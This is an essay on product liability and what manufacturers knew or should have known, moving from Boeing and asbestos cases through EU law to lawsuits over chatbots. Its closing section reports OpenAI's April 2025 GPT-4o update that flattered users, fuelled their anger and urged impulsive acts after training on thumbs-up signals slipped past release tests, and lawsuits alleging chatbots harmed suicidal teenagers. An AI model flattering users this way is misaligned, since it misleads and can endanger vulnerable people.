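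Prosecutors charged Forkner, one of the two pilots, with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had accepted responsibility for the same deception, but its admission did not bind him.

In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found that the 346 people would not have died without Boeing's conspiracy. He made this finding to decide whether their families had rights as crime victims, and it was not a conviction. In 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea.

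Boeing and the Justice Department reached another agreement in May 2025. Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the families, and the department would drop the charge. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for passengers' safety, but that he lacked the authority to refuse. The families challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court.

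In the civil cases, Boeing accepted liability in November 2021 for the deaths in Ethiopia and acknowledged that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victims. Boeing settled most of the claims. In the first to reach a verdict, a federal jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million in November 2025 to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant killed on the Ethiopian flight.

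That jury only had to decide how much Boeing should pay, not what Boeing knew or should have found out about MCAS. The committee's more serious accusations, such as a "culture of concealment", remain the conclusions of its staff. Even the staff wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals to deceive anyone or out of poor judgment.

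## Asbestos insulation: manufacturers held to what experts knew

Boeing had a test result in its files that should have changed its safety analysis, but none of the companies that made asbestos insulation had tested what their products did to the workers who installed them. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still upheld a verdict against six of them, because a manufacturer has to know what an expert in its field would know.

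### Clarence Borel's illness

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. In testimony that Judge Wisdom quoted in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), he described blowing the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but the insulators told each other that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs".

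In 1964 a doctor saw cloudy patches on an X-ray and advised Borel to avoid asbestos dust as much as he could. Early in 1969 doctors diagnosed asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos fibres. A year later surgeons removed his right lung and found mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos also causes. Borel died before the trial, and his widow continued the lawsuit.

The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968, long after Borel must have fallen ill. The medical literature made this hard to believe. In 1924 an English doctor described a case in someone who had woven asbestos for 20 years. American doctors reported cases in insulation workers as early as 1934, and in 1938 the U.S. Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories and urged precautions. One of the manufacturers' expert witnesses agreed that the disease was common knowledge in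 the 1930s.

Their best evidence was a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work "a relatively safe operation". But asbestosis usually takes 10 to 25 years or more to appear, and 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten. A study of New York and New Jersey insulators, which Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published in 1965, showed how much this mattered:

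| Years since first exposure | Men X-rayed | Share with abnormal lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 346 | 10% |
| 10 to 19 | 379 | 44% |
| 20 to 29 | 77 | 73% |
| 30 to 39 | 194 | 87% |
| 40 or more | 121 | 94% |

Almost half of these men had abnormal X-rays. If 95 percent of them had been as new to the trade as the Navy's workers, the figure would have been about 13 percent. The Navy survey had the same weakness as de Havilland's fatigue test, in that its sample did not represent those at risk. The researchers had warned that they would have found considerably more disease among men who had worked steadily in heavy dust.

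In later cases, the manufacturers argued more convincingly that experts could have believed only the textile mills were dangerous, because textile workers breathed far more dust than insulators. The amount of dust does matter, but any manufacturer could have measured it where insulators worked and compared it with the limit of five million particles per cubic foot of air that a conference of government hygienists recommended in 1947. None of them did so, according to the evidence in *Borel*.

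### The duty to know and to test

Judge Wisdom held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". They must keep up with scientific discoveries, and the law presumes that they know about them. They must also test their products, and do more research when the danger is greater. They may not simply wait for others to warn of a danger.

This standard is harder to meet than the one in *Baker*, where the average knitting firm could rely on an official code. An asbestos company could not defend itself by showing that it knew as little as the rest of its industry. The duty to test also required more than reading published research. A manufacturer could learn from medical journals that asbestos dust scars the lungs, but it had to take measurements to find out how much dust its own insulation gave off.

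Courts had already held manufacturers responsible for defects they had not looked for. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* includes the New York case *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), about a car that collapsed because one of its wheels was made of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and nobody claimed that it knew of the defect. The court still held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection, which nobody had carried out, could have found it.

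Three of the six asbestos companies had put warning labels on their packages between 1964 and 1966. The labels advised workers to avoid breathing the dust but did not mention that it could kill. Wisdom called the advice "black humor", since insulators had no way to avoid the dust.

The Borels won under strict liability. In cases about missing warnings, strict liability was close to negligence, because a company had to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. The choice of claim still decided the case, because the jury found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, which defeated his negligence claim but not his strict liability claim. The jury also found two of the companies not negligent, yet strictly liable for failing to warn of the same danger. Wisdom called this result puzzling but let it stand. The total award was $79,436.24.

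The appeal judges decided only that the evidence was enough to support the jury's verdict. In a later case about another insulation worker, Judge Goldberg held that *Borel* did not establish that all asbestos products are unreasonably dangerous as a matter of law.

The judges in *Borel* relied on published research and the companies' lack of testing, and did not find that the companies had hidden what they knew. The jury found none of the companies grossly negligent. Company letters from the 1930s, which came to light later in the 1970s, suggested that some asbestos executives had known about the disease and preferred to keep it quiet. Concealment is a more serious accusation, and proving it does not require a duty to test, because a company that conceals a hazard already knows about it.

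### Hazards that nobody could have known about

The judges in *Borel* did not have to decide whether a manufacturer is liable for a danger that even an expert could not have discovered, because experts had known about asbestosis for decades. The New Jersey Supreme Court faced that question nine years later in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Workers and their families had sued asbestos companies over exposures going back to the 1930s. The companies replied that American doctors had not recognized the danger of insulation until the 1960s. The judges assumed this was true rather than deciding the point, and held without dissent that it was no defence.

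They reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, so the manufacturer's excuse for not knowing of the danger is irrelevant. They quoted Page Keeton, a law professor who had been counsel for one of the asbestos companies in *Borel*. Keeton asked why a company should pay for a risk that "some genius" could have discovered but not for an equally great risk that nobody could.

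The companies objected that they could not include the cost of an unpredictable hazard in a product's price, so everyone would pay through higher insurance premiums. The judges saw some truth in this but thought spreading the cost was better than leaving it with the sick workers.

They also thought a trial about what could have been known would be messy. In their view, a hazard is scientifically knowable if research or tests available at the time could have revealed it, even if no scientist had suspected it. Each side would have to call experts in the history of science, and a jury would have to decide what scientists could have found in a given year.

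Under that definition, even the eruption in *Doughty* was knowable, although the English judges did not hold the factory liable for it. "Knowable" therefore covers more than "ought to have known", unless a court requires only a reasonable search.

The main objection to *Beshada* is that no amount of care can reveal an undiscoverable hazard, so making a company pay for one cannot make it more careful. The judges had a good argument for compensating the workers, but a weaker argument that their rule would prevent accidents.

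The same court retreated two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the tetracycline antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960, when she was a baby, and 1963, and her teeth came in grey. The evidence Justice Schreiber reviewed included a 1956 article reporting that tetracycline accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959 a doctor found dark stains on the teeth of 40 out of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had received massive doses. The manufacturer's expert pointed out that Declomycin had been on sale only since 1959, too recently for anyone to have seen its effect on permanent teeth.

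In November 1962 the manufacturer, Lederle, proposed to the Food and Drug Administration a warning for all its tetracyclines. In early 1963 the agency approved a warning for all of them except Declomycin, for which it saw practically no clinical evidence. Eight doctors complained to Lederle about stained teeth that year, and the Declomycin warning appeared in December.

A jury had found for Lederle, but the New Jersey judges ordered a new trial because the company had clearly known of the danger by the end of 1962 and kept selling the drug without a warning. For the earlier years, they held that a manufacturer is responsible for what it knew and for what it could have learned from information that was "reasonably available or obtainable", which can include complaints from doctors and patients as well as scientific papers. Schreiber wrote that a warning that a product may have an unknowable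 danger "warns one of nothing".

But he made the manufacturer prove that it could not have known. The manufacturer is the expert, often tests its own products, and sells them for profit, so it is better placed than an injured customer to show what the field knew at the time. Britain's section 40 puts a similar burden on employers. A company then has to prove a negative, and may lose because an old literature search left no records. That seems fair, since the company could have kept the records and the customer could not.

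*Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* also gave some support to the warning in *Beshada* about complicated trials. In 1993, when the lawsuit was 15 years old, the New Jersey Supreme Court sent it back for another retrial because of errors in the jury instructions.

Schreiber did not overrule *Beshada* but confined it to its own circumstances. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey concluded in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos manufacturers in the state still could not use the defence, and that this did not violate their right to equal treatment. The LSU Law Center's *Guide to Feldman*, a set of teaching notes, explains *Beshada* as a reaction to a cover-up by the defendants. But the judges in *Beshada* did not mention a cover-up, and their reasoning assumed that the companies had told the truth.

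### Known or knowable

California's highest court chose the narrower rule in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, who had asbestosis, had been an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, working near men who removed and installed insulation. Justice Panelli held that the manufacturers could present evidence that the risk was "neither known nor knowable" with the science of the time. European law allows a version of this defence.

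Panelli feared that a manufacturer held liable for risks experts could not have known about would become the "virtual insurer" of its products. He also drew on an earlier drug case, in which the court had worried that companies would develop fewer new products if later discoveries could make them liable for old ones. That concern is more convincing for a new antibiotic than for insulation that had been on sale for decades.

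Anderson's lawyers objected that asking what a company could have known turns strict liability back into negligence. Mosk, in a separate opinion in *Anderson*, shared the concern and feared that the court was retreating from a doctrine it had pioneered. The majority kept strict liability distinct from negligence in one respect, because a company that knew or could have known of a danger could not argue that leaving out the warning had been reasonable. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the decision as a victory for business groups but also explained that the manufacturer had to prove the risk was unknowable.

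The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, took a similar position in its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a summary of the law that courts often follow but are not bound by. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning is inadequate if a reasonable one would have done so. Unforeseeable risks do not count, and the injured person has to show that manufacturers in the field knew or should have known of the risk. Manufacturers are still liable for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its own design, however much care they took.

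The institute did keep the seller's duty to carry out reasonable tests before selling a product. The law treats the seller as knowing what those tests would have revealed. To hold a company liable for skipping a test, the injured person must therefore show that a reasonable test would have revealed the danger.

### The reward for not looking

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of revealing a hazard that would otherwise do $50 million of harm. A warning would prevent the harm but cost the company $5 million in sales. The test, followed by a warning if necessary, costs on average

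$1 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $2 million

If companies pay only for hazards they actually knew about, skipping the test costs nothing, so the law rewards the company for staying ignorant. If they also pay for hazards that a reasonable test would have revealed, skipping it costs on average

0.2 × $50 million = $10 million

and the test becomes much the cheaper choice. An English judge put the principle in one sentence in 1913, which Lord Macmillan later quoted. A supplier who fails to discover a danger through lack of ordinary care, he wrote, is "in precisely the same position as the person who knows".

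The calculation assumes that every victim sues and wins. If the company expects to pay for less than a fifth of the harm, skipping the test costs it less than $2 million and is again the cheaper choice. This could realistically happen with a disease that takes decades to appear, because by then the worker may be dead and the company bankrupt. Making the manufacturer prove that it could not have known of the danger, as in *Feldman*, helps because more victims are likely to win.

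A whole industry can also keep a hazard unknowable by doing little research. The New Jersey Supreme Court wrote in *Beshada* that the state of the art "is partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research". A duty to carry out reasonable tests addresses part of the problem, but one company's tests may not detect a disease that takes 20 years to develop.

A company that tests its products for hazards also creates evidence against itself, and opponents of liability for AI developers make the same argument. Test results that a company ignored can help to prove gross negligence and justify punitive damages. The companies in *Borel* had no such results. The jury made them pay compensation but did not find any of them grossly negligent.

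## European product liability and the defence that nobody could have known

American courts disagreed in the asbestos cases about who should pay for a danger that nobody could have discovered. European governments argued about the same question for about fifteen years before they agreed on the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The directive, which each member state had to write into its own legislation, makes producers strictly liable for the injuries their defective products cause, unless they prove that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect.

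### The 1985 Directive

Discussions of a European product liability law began around 1970, after the sedative thalidomide had harmed thousands of unborn children. Mr Justice Burton traced their history in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), a High Court case about infected blood. The European Commission's first proposal made a producer liable "whether or not he knew or could have known of the defect". Opponents replied that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and might discourage new products. The governments compromised by adding a defence, Article 7(e), for defects that nobody could have known about, and allowing each country to leave it out, as Luxembourg and Finland did.

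Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Article 7(e), known as the development risk defence, excuses a producer who proves that scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

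### Whose knowledge counts

Britain put the defence into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 in different words. Under the Act, the test is whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission sued Britain because it thought this wording turned strict liability back into negligence, allowing a court to excuse any company that had taken the usual precautions. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), mainly because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the Act.

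But the test they laid out for the defence is hard to meet. It depends on the most advanced knowledge in existence when the product went into circulation, regardless of what the producer itself knew or what its industry's safety standards were. The official code that protected the average knitting firm in *Baker* would not help under Article 7(e), because published research already showed that noise below the code's limit damaged hearing.

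The court's one concession was that the knowledge must have been accessible, and it left national courts to decide what that means. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the judges before they ruled, gave an example that Burton quotes: a study in an international English-language journal counts against a European manufacturer, but one that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in a local Chinese journal does not. Tesauro also thought a single dissenting scientist is enough to make a risk foreseeable, provided the scientist's opinion is in circulation.

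The Manchurian example is less convincing now that software can translate a Chinese paper in seconds. Burton suggested a better example of inaccessible knowledge, unpublished research that a company keeps in its laboratory. On that view, a producer need not know its competitors' secret test results. It would be strange if a company could also call its own secret results inaccessible, but neither court had to decide whether it could.

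The word "enable" causes the same difficulty as "knowable" did in *Beshada*. Read literally, Article 7(e) would not protect the maker of the cover in *Doughty*, because a simple experiment could have revealed the danger. Burton asked instead whether anyone knew, or should have known, of the danger from accessible information. On that reading, the maker would probably escape liability.

### Hepatitis C in donated blood

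The 114 people who sued the National Blood Authority had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since 1 March 1988, when the British Act came into force. By 1975 doctors knew that transfusions were infecting patients with something other than the hepatitis A and B viruses. The American company Chiron identified the virus in the spring of 1988, and details of the first screening test appeared in April 1989. Japan had introduced the test by December 1989 and Germany by July 1990, but England and Wales did not do so until September 1991.

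Before 1989, therefore, the blood service knew that some of its blood would infect patients but had no test to identify which. Two older tests gave indirect evidence of infection. One measured a liver enzyme, which can also be high in people who are overweight or drink heavily, and the other showed whether a donor had once had hepatitis B. The United States adopted both from 1986, but Britain adopted neither.

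Even the new test missed a good deal at first. It caught about 90 percent of donations carrying the most common strain, which made up roughly 40 percent of British infections, and about 30 percent of the others. Overall it would have caught

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

or a little over half of the infected donations.

The claimants argued that infected blood is a defective product, without accusing the blood service of negligence, and Burton agreed. He held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood because patients, unlike doctors, generally did not know about the risk. He refused to consider whether the service could have avoided the infections, or at what cost. After hearing some twenty days of evidence about what the service should have done, he concluded that such an inquiry amounted to a trial about fault.

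The authority had a stronger argument under Article 7(e), where it read "the defect" as the virus in one particular bag, which nobody could have found before the test existed. That reading fits another defence in the same article, for products that were sound when they left the producer, which clearly concerns the individual item. The claimants read "the defect" as the presence of the virus in some of the blood supply, which the service knew about.

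Burton thought the wording could support either side, so he decided the point by looking at the Directive's purpose. The drafting history showed that governments had wanted to protect producers from liability for unknown dangers. Once a danger is known, he held, a producer who keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk", even if he cannot tell which items are dangerous. The blood service's duty to supply hospitals made no difference, because the service could insure itself or accept responsibility in some other way. An occasional flaw can therefore qualify for the defence only until accessible information reveals it.

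His reading separates two situations that negligence law often treats alike:

| State of knowledge when the product was supplied | Negligence in English law | 1985 Directive, as Burton read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the field knew of the hazard | Not liable (*Roe*, *Doughty*) | Not liable if the producer proves that accessible knowledge could not have revealed it |
| Experts knew, but the producer did not | Liable if a careful producer would have found out | Liable |
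| The hazard was known, but no test could find it in a given item | Liable only for carelessness, for example in giving no warning | Liable, unless the public knew of the risk and accepted it |

### Objections to the judgment

A court in Amsterdam had decided a similar case the other way in 1999. In *Scholten v Sanquin*, a patient had caught HIV from a donor whose infection was too recent for the test to detect. The court found the blood defective but allowed the defence, since nobody could have discovered the virus in that donation.

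The practical objection, as with *Beshada*, is that liability cannot prevent an infection that no test can find. Burton answered that the Directive is also meant to compensate people, and the cost per patient may be small. If one bag in 1,000 infects someone and the average award is £50,000, liability adds £50 to the cost of each bag. A private company could add that to its price. The National Health Service does not charge patients for blood, so taxpayers pay, but they are still a wider group than the people who fell ill. Liability might also have encouraged earlier screening, since Britain began screening 21 months after Japan.

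Later English judges have objected to a different part of the decision. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about an artificial hip that broke, Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that a court deciding what safety people are entitled to expect may consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk. That allows some of the evidence Burton excluded, but does not change his reading of Article 7(e). According to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001), the government chose not to appeal Burton's decision to a higher court because it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty.

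Burton has the better argument on the defence. If not knowing which item will do harm were an excuse, a tyre maker who knew that one tyre in a million would burst could keep selling them without ever compensating the people injured. But his decision does not bind courts in the European Union, and the European Court of Justice did not address the point in 1997.

AI developers would usually be in the blood service's position. They know that their models sometimes give dangerous advice or take actions nobody asked for, but they cannot predict which conversation or task will go wrong. On Burton's reading, that unpredictability is no defence. The dispute would then be over whether the product was defective, and a developer could argue that its users know models make mistakes. Burton accepted that the public can knowingly tolerate a risk, as it does with alcohol, but thought this would require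 at least publicity and probably express warnings.

### Software and AI under the new Directive

It was unclear whether software counted as a product under the 1985 Directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes it. The new Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026, and the old Directive still governs earlier products. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital, part of the new Directive's introduction, under which the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

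A court deciding whether a product is defective must now consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release, how people can be expected to use it, and what other products will interact with it. Under the same recital, however, information is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the European Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a printed health tip to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's developer might argue that bad medical advice is also only information. A claimant could reply that the newspaper was sound as an object, whereas the chatbot's purpose is to produce answers. No court has decided the point under the new Directive, which does not yet apply.

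Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. A company therefore cannot claim if an agent damages its servers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. A manufacturer is exempt if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the Directive may not cover an accident during testing before release.

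### Updates and the remaining defence

Under the old law, a producer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it had released the product. Software companies cannot use this defence while they control the product, and the Directive counts the ability to send updates as control. They are liable for an update that introduces a defect, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

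Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development risk defence but applies it to a longer period. The manufacturer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on sale "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, researchers publish a dangerous flaw in June, and the flaw injures a user in September. Under the old wording, only what was discoverable in January mattered, so the developer would have had a defence. Under the new wording, the developer probably has no defence, because it could have read the research and updated the model in the summer.

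Because of the word "or", a manufacturer could argue that it may choose the earlier date. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Directive, under which courts assess a product's safety as of the moment it leaves the manufacturer's control, and manufacturers can be liable for missing safety updates. If a company runs a model on its own servers, the model may not leave the company's control until the company withdraws it. The developer then has to keep up with research for the whole life of the product, as *Stokes v GKN* required of employers, but the standard is the best knowledge available to anyone.

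### Proof when the system is hard to understand

A user harmed by a model cannot inspect its training or test results. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

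The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not disclose the evidence, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Another presumption, aimed at complex technology, covers claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or its link to the damage. If they show that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

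How much this helps will depend on what judges regard as excessive difficulty. A user who says that a chatbot's answers worsened an illness could probably show that the link is hard to prove, but would still have to show that the link is likely. The company's logs and tests may be the best evidence of that, which makes disclosure the more valuable of the two rules. Claimants in Europe can also use a company's records against it without having to prove that it was careless.

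### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria had published a draft, but as of 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

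Most of the countries that have made their position known are keeping the defence. Inside Privacy listed nine in June 2026: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Hungary restricts the defence for medicines, and Germany excludes genetically engineered products from it. Finland's draft still omits the defence, so a company selling the same model in both Finland and Germany could be liable for an undiscoverable defect only in Finland.

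A country that wants to keep an existing exclusion of the defence must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Countries may introduce new exclusions later, but only for specific categories of product and for reasons of public interest. A government could in principle use that power to remove the defence for some AI systems.

Britain has left the EU, and the 1987 Act still applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

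### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Under product liability law, courts decide after an accident whether the product was safe enough for the uses one could expect. European machinery law requires the manufacturer to consider those uses, including misuse, before selling the machine. The current rules date from 2006, and Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces them in January 2027. Both require a risk assessment that covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing machine risks, gives examples such as a reflex when something jams, carelessness, taking the easiest way to do a job, and pressure to keep the machine running.

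A designer might fit a press that stamps parts out of sheet metal with two buttons and make it close only while the operator holds both down, so that the operator's hands stay away from the tool. The press is safe when used as intended. But the work is repetitive, and an operator might wedge one button down with a piece of wood to free a hand for positioning the next sheet, and may leave that hand under the tool. The instructions forbid this, but anyone who has worked in a factory could predict it.

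The designer therefore has to allow for a wedged button, usually with a control that works only if the operator presses both buttons within half a second of each other and releases both before the next stroke. A wedged button then stops the press. Placing the buttons far enough apart prevents the operator from pressing both with the hand and elbow of one arm. A colleague could still reach in from the side, so the press also needs a fixed guard or a light beam that stops the machine.

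The law also sets the order of these measures. The manufacturer must first remove the hazard through design as far as possible, then add guards and other protection, and use warnings only for the risk that remains. A warning in the manual against wedging the buttons does not replace a control that makes wedging pointless. The asbestos companies' advice to avoid breathing the dust would have been inadequate for the same reason.

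The 2023 Regulation extends the risk assessment to machines that change their own behaviour after sale. The manufacturer must consider hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market and that could arise as it develops in the intended way. This requirement does not apply to chatbots, which are not legally machines. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems more generally.

"Readily predictable" still leaves room for dispute. A manufacturer is not responsible for every absurd use of a press, but it can learn a good deal about likely misuse by watching people work and reading accident records. Once a customer has reported a wedged button, the manufacturer can hardly claim that the next case was unforeseeable.

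## ChatGPT and self-harm: what the lawsuits say OpenAI knew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks even though some of its own testers had felt uneasy about it.

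### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made other changes. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

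Before the release, automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour gave generally good results. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release included questions about suicide and health, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, and the company had been discussing the risk for a while, but no release test measured it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

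OpenAI also has experienced employees talk to each new model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some said this one "felt" slightly off. They worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. These impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it went ahead because the trial users had liked the model. It later described this as "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weak evidence, because people often like flattery. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and trial users approve of 90 percent of the sycophantic updates and 60 percent of the others. After a successful trial, the chance that the update is sycophantic is

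(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14

which is higher than before the trial. If the expert testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of sycophantic updates but only 10 percent of the others, their unease raises the chance to

(0.09 × 0.6) ÷ (0.09 × 0.6 + 0.54 × 0.1) = 0.5

With these invented figures, the testers' vague impression is much better evidence than the measured result. But half of the updates that made them uneasy would still be harmless, so a company that cancelled all of those would lose good work. It would have been less wasteful for OpenAI to leave the old version running for a few more days, ask the testers what bothered them, and have somebody check a sample of answers for flattery. The company already had part of the information and could have found out the rest this way.

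OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a release over the model's behaviour even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. After this acknowledgement, it can hardly argue that such use is unforeseeable. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a computer outage, although, unlike an air accident report, it comes from the company that made the mistake.

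### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An early ruling on what a chatbot developer owes its users came in a case against another company, Character Technologies, which runs an app where people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. The founders had developed an earlier model while working at Google. The *Order* (2025), by Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, decided which of Garcia's claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the claimant's account is true, so the order contains no findings about what anyone did or knew.

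The defendants argued that the app was a service and therefore outside product liability law. American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and the European Court of Justice took a similar view of the printed health tip in *Krone*. Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over defects in the app's design, such as the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. Design and content are easier to separate in a ride-hailing app that distracts a driver, as in one of the cases Conway cited, than in a chatbot, whose design does harm mainly through what the chatbot writes.

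The defendants also said they had no duty to prevent a suicide, because they had no special relationship with the boy. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control over an app like a hospital's custody of a patient. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" that they can control. Garcia had alleged many times that the defendants knew of the dangers. Conway held that they had created such a risk by releasing the app, and allowed the negligence claim to proceed.

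Garcia had to meet a stricter test for her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to allege that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. She alleged that Google's employees had researched the dangers of the earlier model and that Google had refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies. Conway held that these facts, if true, could support an inference of actual knowledge. This claim would have been harder to bring if Google had done no safety research.

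The main defence was free speech. Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech under the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech, because it was unclear whether words a model strings together express anybody's message. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that interim victories like Garcia's may give claimants "false hope" about how such cases will end. Garcia's case settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence about what Character Technologies or Google knew, and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

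### What the Raine family says OpenAI knew

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April, after months of confiding in ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it was the first suit of its kind against the company. The April update came two weeks after Adam's death and cannot have affected him, but his parents allege that GPT-4o was already dangerously agreeable.

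The family's law firm makes three different claims about knowledge in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*:

| Allegation | What it would show, if proved |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet" | OpenAI knew of the general hazard, if he said it early enough |
| OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm | OpenAI held the information about this user, even if no employee saw it |
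| OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single questions | OpenAI could have found out that its safeguards weakened in long conversations |

The software allegedly gave every message a score for signs of self-harm. Of the 377 it flagged, 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16, yet OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. The family adds that OpenAI had technology that could look for patterns across whole conversations and "would have revealed" the danger, which suggests that nobody had applied it to his. The last photograph he uploaded scored zero, which helps OpenAI argue that its software did not recognize the emergency but also supports the family's point that judging messages one at a time was not enough.

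It is unclear whether a company knows what its software has recorded if no employee has read it. In *Bank of New England* the judges added together what different employees knew, and here there may have been no employee to start from. In negligence, where "ought to have known" is enough, the argument is likely to be about how much checking was reasonable. If users send a billion messages a day and the software wrongly flags 0.2 percent of them, there are

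1,000,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000,000

false alarms every day, far too many for people to read. But OpenAI did not have to read them all. It could have looked only at accounts that collected many high scores within a few months, and started with those belonging to children.

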